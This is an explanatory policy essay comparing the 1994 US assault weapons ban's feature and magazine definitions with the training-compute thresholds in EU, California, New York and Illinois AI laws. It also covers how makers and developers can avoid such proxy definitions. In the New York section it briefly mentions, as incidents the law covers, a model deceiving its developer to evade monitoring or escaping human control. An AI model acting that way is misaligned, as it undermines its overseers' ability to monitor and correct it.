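# The 1994 Assault Weapons Ban as a Precedent for Defining Regulated AI by Compute or Architecture

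## How the 1994 ban defined an assault weapon

The federal assault weapons ban was a United States law in force from 13 September 1994 to 13 September 2004. It prohibited the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain semiautomatic guns, and the transfer and possession of ammunition magazines holding more than ten rounds. Congress passed it as Title XI, Subtitle A of a much larger crime act, after several years of hearings prompted by a school shooting in Stockton, California, in January 1989, when a man with a semiautomatic version of the AK-47 killed five children. The law defined the banned guns partly by listing models and partly by counting outward features, such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts. Gun makers removed some of those features and continued to sell the altered guns legally.

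The 1994 ban is relevant to AI regulation because several AI laws and bills also define what they cover by an indirect measure, usually the amount of computation used to train a model, sometimes combined with a description of the type of model.

### Proxy definitions

Legislators who want to restrict something dangerous often cannot write the danger itself into the law. Police cannot observe the chance that a passing driver will kill someone, so traffic law sets a speed limit, which they can check. Such a rule relies on a proxy definition, which uses something easy to observe in place of the danger the law is aimed at. The fit is never exact. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers harmless things, as a speed limit does on an empty road, and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones, such as driving at the speed limit on black ice.

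Those errors exist on the day the law takes effect. Others arise later through avoidance, when makers lawfully change a product so that it falls outside the definition. A proxy invites more avoidance when the property it measures matters less to the product's usefulness. If makers can drop that property and keep everything customers want, the definition will soon miss many of the products it was meant to cover.

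### Semiautomatic and automatic fire

The 1994 ban dealt with semiautomatic guns, a term many people misunderstand. A semiautomatic gun fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, and uses some of the energy of that shot to eject the spent cartridge and load the next. An automatic gun, or machine gun, keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger down and the ammunition lasts. Many military rifles, including the M-16, the US Army's standard rifle from the Vietnam War, let the soldier choose between the two modes. The Colt AR-15, the M-16's civilian counterpart, fires only semiautomatically.

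Machine guns were already strictly controlled by 1994. Congress began taxing and registering them in 1934 and closed the register to new ones in 1986 (Jacobs, 2015, *Why Ban "Assault Weapons"?*). Jacobs, a critic of assault weapon bans, thinks much of the bans' popularity comes from people mistaking assault weapons for machine guns.

Semiautomatic guns reload themselves, while bolt-action, lever-action and pump-action guns have to be worked by hand between shots. Accounts differ somewhat on how much this affects the rate of fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (December 2004), a briefing for members of Congress, described semiautomatics as firing at the same rate as revolvers, since both fire as fast as a finger can pull the trigger. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study for the Justice Department's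 research institute, described them as firing somewhat faster than guns that do not reload themselves.

Many ordinary hunting rifles and target pistols are also semiautomatic, and Congress did not want to ban those. It therefore could not define assault weapons by their firing mechanism alone and had to distinguish among semiautomatic guns.

### The named guns

The text of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-322* (1994) gives the term "semiautomatic assault weapon" (assault weapon, for short) two kinds of meaning, and a gun that met either fell under the ban. One was a list of nine groups:

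- AK-pattern rifles from Norinco, Mitchell and Poly Technologies, in all models
- the Israeli Uzi and Galil
- the Beretta AR-70
- the Colt AR-15
- three rifles from the Belgian maker Fabrique Nationale: the FN/FAL, FN/LAR and FNC
- the SWD M-10, M-11, M-11/9 and M-12
- the Steyr AUG
- the Intratec TEC-9, TEC-DC9 and TEC-22
- shotguns with a revolving cylinder, such as the Street Sweeper and Striker 12

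A maker could evade a list of names by renaming its gun, so Congress extended the list to "copies or duplicates" of the named guns "in any caliber". A rival company's version of the AR-15 was as illegal as Colt's, and chambering it for a different cartridge did not exempt it. The shotgun entry was broader, covering guns "such as (or similar to)" its two examples and describing them by a mechanism, the revolving cylinder. The other eight groups covered only the named models and their copies.

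### The features test

The act applied a features test to semiautomatic guns it did not ban by name. Rifles, pistols and shotguns each had their own list of features, and a gun with at least two features from its list counted as an assault weapon.

| | Rifles | Pistols | Shotguns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Semiautomatics that can take a detachable magazine | Semiautomatics that can take a detachable magazine | All semiautomatics |
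| Items counted | Folding or telescoping stock | Magazine that attaches outside the pistol grip | Folding or telescoping stock |
| | Pistol grip protruding conspicuously beneath the action | Threaded barrel able to take a barrel extender, flash suppressor, forward handgrip or silencer | Pistol grip protruding conspicuously beneath the action |
| | Bayonet mount | Shroud that lets the shooter hold the barrel without being burned | Fixed magazine holding more than 5 rounds |
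| | Flash suppressor, or threaded barrel designed to take one | Unloaded weight of 50 ounces (about 1.4 kg) or more | Ability to take a detachable magazine |
| | Grenade launcher | Being a semiautomatic version of an automatic gun | |
| Result | Assault weapon with 2 of 5 | Assault weapon with 2 of 5 | Assault weapon with 2 of 4 |

The stock is the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder, and the action is the mechanism that loads and fires the cartridge. A magazine feeds cartridges into the gun, and a shooter can replace an empty detachable magazine with a full one within seconds. A flash suppressor is a fitting at the muzzle that reduces the light from burning gas.

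Supporters of the ban argued that grips and barrel shrouds help a shooter keep control while firing many rounds quickly, and opponents answered that the same parts serve lawful owners. Koper and colleagues concluded that the gun provision relied on features that "have little to do with the weapons' operation". That description fits the rifle list, where nearly every feature is an attachment or a matter of shape, but it fits the pistol and shotgun lists less well. One pistol criterion, being a semiautomatic version of a machine gun, is not a removable part, and the magazine criteria on the shotgun list directly affect how many shots a person can fire before stopping.

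### One rifle, step by step

As an example of the test, suppose a company other than Colt builds an AR-15-pattern rifle in 1995 with a fixed stock, a pistol grip, a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor screwed onto a threaded barrel.

The first step is to check the exemptions. None applies, because the rifle is new, semiautomatic, and not on the act's list of protected sporting guns. If it is an exact copy of the Colt AR-15, it is banned under the act's list of named guns, which includes copies, and there is no need to count its features. If it differs enough to fall outside that list, its features must be counted, because the features test applies to semiautomatic rifles that accept a detachable magazine.

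| Change to the rifle | Items left | Status |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pistol grip, bayonet mount, flash suppressor on threaded barrel (3) | Banned |
| Unscrew the flash suppressor | Pistol grip, bayonet mount, threaded barrel (3) | Banned |
| Fit a barrel without threads as well | Pistol grip, bayonet mount (2) | Banned |
| Remove the bayonet mount as well | Pistol grip (1) | Legal |

Removing only the flash suppressor does not lower the count, because the act treats a suppressor and the threads made for it as a single item. The maker could also have got down to one item by keeping the suppressor and removing the pistol grip and the bayonet mount. A folding stock would have been a fourth item, and the maker would have had to remove one more feature.

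The legal rifle in the last row fires the same cartridge at the same speed as the banned one in the first, and takes the same magazines. Makers could also have built the rifle so that it could not take a detachable magazine, and the features test would then not have applied to it, even with a bayonet mount. That would have changed how the gun works, since its owner could no longer swap an empty magazine for a full one, and the rifles that makers sold in place of the AR-15 kept the detachable magazine.

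### Magazines

A separate clause restricted any magazine, belt, drum or similar device that held more than 10 rounds or could readily be converted to do so, except fixed tubes that work only with .22 rimfire ammunition. Congress banned transferring or possessing these devices but, unlike with the guns, did not ban manufacturing them.

The magazine limit applied regardless of the gun, so it affected far more of the market than the ban on assault weapons did. Koper and colleagues calculated that about 40 percent of the semiautomatic handgun models on sale before the ban, and most of the semiautomatic rifle models, came with a large-capacity magazine or had a variant that did. They also considered such magazines arguably an assault weapon's most functionally important feature. The magazine limit is also a proxy definition, since the ten-round cutoff is arbitrary. But it sets a numerical threshold,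 and magazine capacity is close to a measure of the harm that worried Congress, which was how many people one shooter could hit before having to reload.

### Exemptions and grandfathering

Congress exempted guns that a shooter works by hand with a bolt, pump, lever or slide, as well as antiques, permanently disabled guns, semiautomatic rifles that cannot take a detachable magazine of more than five rounds, and semiautomatic shotguns that cannot hold more than five rounds. An appendix also exempted sporting rifles and shotguns by name. Halstead counted around 650 of them in *The Assault Weapons Ban* (2003), a legal analysis for Congress.

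Most of the appendix had no effect because it lists bolt-action, lever-action and single-shot rifles, which the ban would not have covered anyway. Koper and colleagues report that only 86 of the guns were semiautomatic, and they describe the appendix as one of several amendments that legislators made to win wider support for the bill. Under the act, a gun's absence from the appendix did not make it illegal, and nobody could remove a gun from the appendix while the ban lasted.

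The protection covered each gun only in the form its maker was producing on 1 October 1993. The U.S. Congress listed the Ruger Mini-14, a semiautomatic rifle, in the appendix with the note "w/o folding stock". The same rifle with a folding stock had the same internal mechanism, but it was not protected and had to go through the features test. The folding stock counted as one feature, so any second feature on the test's list would have made the rifle an assault weapon.

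The appendix also gave opponents of the ban a legal argument. Many of the 86 semiautomatics take detachable magazines, and some accept large ones, so owners and makers of banned guns argued that Congress had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by outlawing their weapons and sparing others that worked the same way. They were objecting to under-inclusion. The courts rejected the claim, Halstead reports, because Congress could reasonably separate guns common in violent crime from guns suited to sport even where the two worked alike. In one such case, *Olympic Arms v. Buckles*, which Jacobs quotes, a federal appeals court held that a classification does not fail for lack of "mathematical nicety". The court applied the most lenient standard of review, which requires only a rational basis for the law, so its ruling establishes that Congress may use a rough proxy but has little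 bearing on how well this one worked.

The grandfathering of existing guns and magazines was a larger gap. Anyone who lawfully owned an assault weapon on 13 September 1994 could keep it, sell it or give it away. It was therefore legal to own a rifle made in 1993 but a federal felony to own an identical one made in 1995. Americans owned more than 1.5 million assault weapons when the ban began, and Koper and colleagues cite gun industry estimates of at least 25 million large-capacity magazines in the country the following year.

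The definition of a prohibited magazine included its date of manufacture. Foreign magazines made before the ban did not count as prohibited devices, so importers could still bring them in, and they imported millions. The act required serial numbers on new large-capacity magazines, which makers could still produce for police and government buyers. A magazine without a serial number was presumed legal to possess, and if a defendant claimed an exemption, the prosecution bore the burden of proof.

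### What the ban prohibited

The act barred almost everyone from making, transferring or possessing a gun that met the definition. The exceptions were government agencies, police, guards at nuclear sites, retired officers who received the gun from their department, and licensed manufacturers doing authorized tests. The act imposed nothing on guns outside the definition. The maker of a rifle with only one listed feature did not have to test it, file a report or notify an official under the act. Makers therefore had a strong commercial reason to find out exactly what the definition covered.

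### Two redesigns

The Intratec TEC-9, a cheap pistol that looks like a small submachine gun, was the assault weapon that turned up most often in crime. The ban listed it by name, and it also had at least three of the five features on the pistol list: a magazine in front of the grip, a threaded barrel and a barrel shroud. After the ban, Intratec brought out the AB-10 (for "after ban"), which had no threaded barrel or shroud. Koper and colleagues write that it was otherwise identical to the TEC-9. It kept the magazine in front of the grip, so it still had one of the three features.

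Colt did much the same with the AR-15. The Match Target H-Bar, one of several legal variations on the rifle, came without the flash suppressor, threaded barrel and bayonet lug. It kept the pistol grip, so it too had one feature from the list.

Both companies changed only what they had to and kept the firing mechanism and the detachable magazine. The AB-10 accepted the old 32-round magazines made for the TEC-9, and the Match Target accepted magazines made for the AR-15 and the army's M-16. The law limited newly made magazines to ten rounds but grandfathered older ones, so a buyer could legally combine a new gun with an old magazine and have something very close to what Congress had set out to prohibit.

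Other makers also sold legal substitutes. Koper and colleagues list the Cobray PM11 and PM12 as substitutes for the SWD pistols, along with "Sporter" versions of the Uzi and the FN/FAL family. Critics said the companies were circumventing the law, but the companies said they were complying with it, and under the act's wording they were.

### What counted as a copy

The act banned copies of the AR-15, but federal authorities emphasized exact copies, so removing a flash hider or a bayonet mount was enough to turn a banned model into a legal substitute. The Match Target was therefore legal, although it differed from the AR-15 by only a few fittings at the muzzle. The ban did cover the exact AR-15 copies that companies such as DPMS, Eagle and Olympic sold under their own brands.

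The narrow reading was plausible. The court in *Olympic Arms* took the clause's purpose to be stopping manufacturers from escaping liability "by simply changing the name" of a listed gun, which is a much narrower aim than stopping them from changing the gun. Congress had also dropped a ban on "substantial substitutes" while drafting the bill. Still, the reading had considerable practical effect. By December 1997 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which applied the definition, had identified 118 model and caliber variations as assault weapons, and the redesigned guns were not among them.

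### The stricter rule for imports

Imported guns also had to pass an older, stricter test. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, a foreign gun meant for ordinary buyers may enter the country only if guns of its kind are generally recognized as well suited to sport or easily adapted to it. Congress left it to the executive branch to decide which guns meet this "sporting purposes" test.

In 1989, after the Stockton shooting, ATF decided that a foreign semiautomatic rifle failed the test if it had any one of several military features, including those Congress later put into the features test. One feature was enough to bar a foreign rifle, while the 1994 act required two. Halstead reports that foreign manufacturers avoided this rule too, by reconfiguring their rifles to look more like sporting guns and shipping them under new model numbers, until some had lost every military feature except the ability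 to take a large detachable magazine.

The Clinton administration responded in April 1998 by also barring imports of rifles that could accept a large-capacity magazine made for a military rifle, whatever their external features. Koper and colleagues count 58 models that could no longer be imported, while Halstead counts 56. Many were modeled on the AK-47 but lacked its pistol grip, flash suppressor or bayonet mount, and had been legal under the 1994 act.

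The 1998 rule was based on what a rifle could do, and a maker could not comply by removing a fitting. The administration could also adopt it without a vote in Congress, because the 1968 act set a broad standard and left the details to officials. Only Congress could change the details of the 1994 act, which were written into the statute. So after April 1998 an importer could not bring in a plain rifle built to take AK-47 magazines, while Colt, in Connecticut, could keep making its Match Target rifle, which took M-16 magazines.

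## How AI rules decide which models they cover

The 1994 act's magazine clause set a numerical limit of ten rounds, and the main AI safety laws also use a numerical threshold. Theirs is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of the US laws classify a general-purpose model above the threshold as a frontier model and give its developer duties that developers of smaller models don't have.

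### What training compute measures

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model. They run text through it in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, compare its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. These steps all consist of multiplying and adding. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one such calculation on two numbers. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

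The laws count the total number of floating-point operations, so a slow cluster of chips that runs for a year can reach the same figure as a fast one that runs for a month. Engineers also rate chips in floating-point operations per second, and the two units are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mistakenly defines the laws' unit as operations per second.

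For a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two passes through the network. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but for a large model they rarely change the total much.

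Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4×10^11) that its developer trains on 15 trillion tokens (1.5×10^13):

6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 FLOP

EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while California's frontier law covers only models trained with more than 10^26. A model between the two thresholds would therefore be presumed a systemic risk in the EU but fall outside California's law.

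The other way to get the figure is from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, but they average 37.5 percent of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 6×10^18 operations a second, and after 6 million seconds, or about 69 days, the total is again 3.6×10^25. The run would pass the EU threshold after about 19 days. To pass California's, the developer would need to run the same chips for about 193 days or use more of them.

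A developer can do either calculation before training starts. The US laws depend on this because their definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun a training run and intends to use enough compute to exceed the threshold. Outsiders seldom know how many tokens a company used, so they often have to estimate compute from its chips and training dates.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count in the formula. If the model above sent each token through one eighth of its parameters, training would take 4.5×10^24 operations, which is under the EU line, with no change in its total parameter count. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two corporate lawyers, point out in their commentary *Beyond FLOPs* that training on images and audio can take more calculation than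 training on text, and that different training methods can raise or lower the total considerably.

The state laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies afterwards. They count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot lower the total by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. They do not count inference compute, the computation used when people run the finished model.

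### The compute lines

| Rule | Training compute | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | October 2023 | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption that the developer can rebut | Adopted June 2024 | In force for these models since August 2025 |
| US Treasury outbound investment rule | 10^25 (10^24 for biological data) for a prohibition, 10^23 for a duty to notify | In effect from 2 January 2025 | In force |
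| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Filing duty from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Not enacted; one sponsor has since published a revised version |
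| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Reportedly 10^25 | Leaked 16 October 2026 | Draft, under revision |

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy through the 2023 executive order. According to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed it at the time, and the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. State legislators then borrowed the figure. New York's act at first combined it with other criteria, but the March 2026 amendment replaced them with California's wording, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The agreement among the US laws is therefore not evidence that several legislatures separately found that danger begins at 10^26. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the EU and the US chose different thresholds without explaining either.

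The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. Using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 as of May 2026. The EU threshold thus covered about six times as many models as the California one. The true counts are probably higher, because leading developers seldom publish their training compute and Epoch can count only the models it has enough information to estimate.

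The EU figure also has a different legal effect. In California, a general-purpose model at 1.1×10^26 is a frontier model however harmless it is, and the definition gives its developer no grounds to contest this. In the EU, the developer of a model above 10^25 can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case, and officials can correct individual results when the threshold covers too much or too little. The 1994 ban had no similar process, so the maker of a rifle with two listed features could not escape it by showing that criminals never used the rifle.

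A 2026 White House order set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release but specified no compute threshold. It left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much compute brings a model within the scheme, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### Broad data and general output

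Besides meeting the compute threshold, a frontier model under the three state laws must be a foundation model, a term defined by three conditions. In California's statute, as the legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces it, the model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these conditions word for word. So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which adds only that the model must be available or in use in interstate or foreign commerce.

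These conditions exclude narrow systems. If a company used 2×10^26 operations to train a model that could only forecast the weather, none of the three state laws would cover it. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would. It defined an advanced AI system by compute alone, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

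The descriptive wording is less precise than the number. The statutes do not define "broad", so it is unclear whether a data set containing only computer code, but in every programming language, would qualify. "Designed for" refers to what the developer intended, while "adaptable to" refers to what other people could use the model to build. The 1994 features test also included a vague phrase, a pistol grip that "protrudes conspicuously", among items that anyone could check, such as a bayonet mount. The vagueness matters little for today's largest language models, which plainly meet all three conditions, but it would matter more for a very large model built for one field.

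The 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. These models can be useful, and possibly dangerous, with much less training than a general language model. The California, New York and Illinois laws have no separate threshold for them, and a model trained only on DNA might also fail the "broad data set" condition. A biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have fallen under the 2023 order, but none of the three state laws covers it, even though all three include help with a biological weapon among the catastrophic risks they address.

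The 2023 order also included a size test. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabeled data), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. A company could easily check the parameter count, but the last condition required a judgment about danger. Until the Commerce Department could settle the technical details, the order's reporting requirement depended on compute alone. The Trump administration rescinded the order before the fuller definition had much practical effect.

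EU law covers general-purpose models in two tiers. The lower tier includes any model general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission treats the 10^23 figure as an indication, not a fixed rule. The figure comes from these guidelines, although CSIS attributes it to the act itself. A model that only transcribes speech can meet both criteria and still fall outside the category, because it does a single narrow job. The 10^25 presumption applies in the upper tier.

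The output test concerns what a model produces, and the 2023 order's parameter test concerned its size, so neither depends on architecture. No law or bill in the table defines its coverage by architecture alone. The state laws define an AI model as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which covers transformers and any design that might replace them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe several newer designs that need less arithmetic, including state space models, which calculate on combined "states" instead of on each token individually. A developer that switched from a transformer to one of these would still be covered unless the change brought its total computation below the threshold. If legislators had defined a frontier model as a transformer above a certain size, developers could have avoided coverage by changing the design, much as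 gun makers did by removing fittings.

### What a developer must do above the line

Under the state laws and the EU act, a model above the compute threshold is still legal, but its developer has extra duties. The Treasury rule is the closest to a ban, but it restricts investors and doesn't stop Chinese companies from building AI systems. It prohibits certain US investments in Chinese companies developing systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires investors to notify the Treasury above 10^23.

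Under New York's act, for example, a company that trains a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations in 2027 and operates it in New York must publish a transparency report by the day of release. The report must give the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. If the company learns of a critical safety incident, it must report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A critical safety incident would include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

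The company also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

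Large developers, which the act identifies by revenue, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model. They must normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's running costs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

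The act does not require models to reach any set level of safety. Each company writes its own framework, and New York can penalize a company for failing to follow it. The act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and a developer can meet the requirement by completing the filing and paying its share.

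California's duties are similar, though CSIS gives the usual deadline for reporting an incident there as 15 days. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and may not make the fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own framework, but does not certify that the model is safe.

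The EU act requires developers of models above its 10^25 line to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, including evaluation by outside experts in some cases. Developers in the lower tier only have to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy.

Under the 1994 ban, no test or report could make a banned gun legal to sell to the public, so Colt would have lost the civilian market for the AR-15 if it had left the rifle unchanged. A developer that passes 10^26 operations keeps its product and whatever it gained from the extra training, but bears the cost of compliance. It therefore has less to gain from avoiding the rule than Colt had, at least while the duties are mostly publishing and reporting. An over-inclusive threshold also does less harm than an over-inclusive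 gun ban, because a harmless model above it stays on sale, though its developer bears what Maldonado calls a "compliance tax".

The laws also treat older products differently. The 1994 act exempted guns already in private hands. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers a company that "has trained" a frontier model, so training before the state's act took effect still counts. A company need not publish a transparency report for a model it has already released, but it must publish one when it substantially modifies that model. Its framework must apply to all its frontier models, including older ones.

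Some of the bills before Congress would move closer to a ban. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would publish transparency reports, and larger ones would also publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions are adequate. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after a written finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. A provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination, would lapse after 45 days. The bill's compute threshold determines which developers the secretary can reach. The secretary must then find evidence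 of danger before stopping anything, whereas the 1994 act's proxy definition alone decided whether a gun was legal.

A law with a low threshold can still be weak. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reportedly set the threshold in its draft bill at a tenth of the state figure, which would cover more models. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because outside evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language overriding state laws.

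*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the two proposals that would go furthest, both from early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers of advanced models to obtain approval before releasing them. If a compute threshold decided which models needed that approval, a developer whose model was just above it could be barred from selling the model, and would have a much stronger reason to stay below.

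## The argument that compute thresholds repeat the ban's mistake

A developer that wants to keep a model below a compute threshold is in roughly the position Colt was in when the 1994 ban took effect. It knows exactly what the law counts, and it can alter its product until the count comes out right. Laid out in full, the argument that AI laws have the same weakness as the gun law goes like this:

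1. Congress wanted fewer people shot, but the features test mostly counted parts that had little to do with how a gun fired.
2. Makers could remove those parts cheaply, and the gun that was left was about as dangerous.
3. They did so, and went on selling close substitutes for the banned guns.
4. AI laws also count a stand-in. Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and training compute is only an indirect sign of that.
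5. Developers can lower a model's training compute, or stop just short of the threshold, at little cost to what the model can do.
6. So developers will build up to the line, and the risk will remain.

Compute is a proxy for dangerous capability, but many proxy definitions work tolerably well. The argument depends mostly on the claim that developers can easily cut compute and keep the dangerous capability. A gun maker lost almost nothing by leaving off a bayonet mount. If a model trained with half the compute is noticeably weaker, cutting compute has also made it less dangerous, and the comparison with the ban fails on that point.

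The argument also assumes that developers have enough reason to stay below the compute threshold, which is doubtful unless the duties above it become much heavier.

### Who has compared the two

Few writers seem to have compared compute thresholds to the assault weapons ban outright. The clearest case is a September 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. It began with *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a corporate lawyer's post about campaigns to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Some campaigners define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objected that a court could apply that definition only after the harm, and wanted governments to ban specific precursors instead, just as nuclear agreements use fixed quantities such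 as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The lawyer preferred thresholds based on what a system can do, such as copying itself without help, but expected policymakers to fall back on compute because it is easier to measure. Company lawyers would then look for ways around the number. The post compares this to corporate tax avoidance, in which multinationals legally achieve perhaps 80 percent of what the law was meant to prevent. The lawyer argued that a ban on AGI could not work with that much avoidance. In this respect, the AI case may be worse than the gun case. A gun law that keeps only a fifth of its targets off the market might still save some lives, but a single developer that gets around an AGI ban could cause the disaster.

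In the comments, one reader noted that the gun law's supporters had campaigned for a ban on assault weapons without putting the details in the slogan, and that Congress had supplied them afterwards. The lawyer replied that, whatever the law's flaws, courts could apply it because it listed models, features and magazine sizes. On this view, the 1994 act is a good precedent for AI law, at least in its precision.

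Another commenter treated the ban as a warning. This commenter thought limiting how many shots a person can fire before reloading was a coherent aim, but much of the rest of the law was "largely aesthetic", and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The commenter wanted the American and Chinese governments to forbid building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by any method, including unlisted ones. The lawyer doubted this would work, because company lawyers will look for a way around whatever governments sign.

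The commenter who brought up the gun law's failure thought a compute limit could succeed or fail depending on whether dangerous AI systems need a great deal of computation. If superintelligence requires training runs 10 or 1,000 times larger than those of 2025, the commenter advised capping the size of training runs immediately and permanently. If cheap improvements in method are enough, the commenter had no policy to suggest. As a reason to worry about that second case, the commenter noted that about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000.

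A gun-rights website has also compared AI rules with gun control. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* criticizes proposals from the campaign group ControlAI, including a ban on superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. The writer accepts that governments could enforce such rules for a while, since a huge data center is about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and the writer thinks 3D-printed guns have already shown that controlling the big manufacturers does not contain a technology. The article does not discuss feature lists or compute thresholds, and the failure it describes is different from that of the 1994 ban. The companies that got around the ban were mostly established manufacturers working openly and within the law, while this writer is worried about amateurs unknown to regulators.

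*LLMs breach a threshold*, a newsletter essay, makes a similar complaint about compute limits using another precedent, the US export controls on powerful computers, which at one point covered Apple's Power Mac. Those controls are closer to the AI laws in one way, because they also set a numerical limit on computing. But their limit had become too broad by the time it covered a desktop computer, whereas the main complaint about the ban's features test is that it missed guns that worked the same way as the banned ones.

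### The same objection without guns

Several critics of compute thresholds have reached much the same conclusion without mentioning guns. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write that a definition based on FLOP will always be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. In their view, some developers might move to designs that need less computation, while others might keep the standard transformer design but train it only up to the threshold. The second response would leave models more error-prone, biased and harmful than if they had been trained further, so the law would cause some of the problems it was meant to prevent.

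The prediction that developers will stop at the threshold doesn't fit the gun comparison very well. Buyers of Colt's Match Target gave up little, whereas Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn assume that a model held below the threshold would be worse than one trained with more compute. Their point about more efficient designs is closer to what the gun makers did, because the developer keeps the capability and reduces only the number of operations. They still want a clear line of some kind, since they think a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty for developers.

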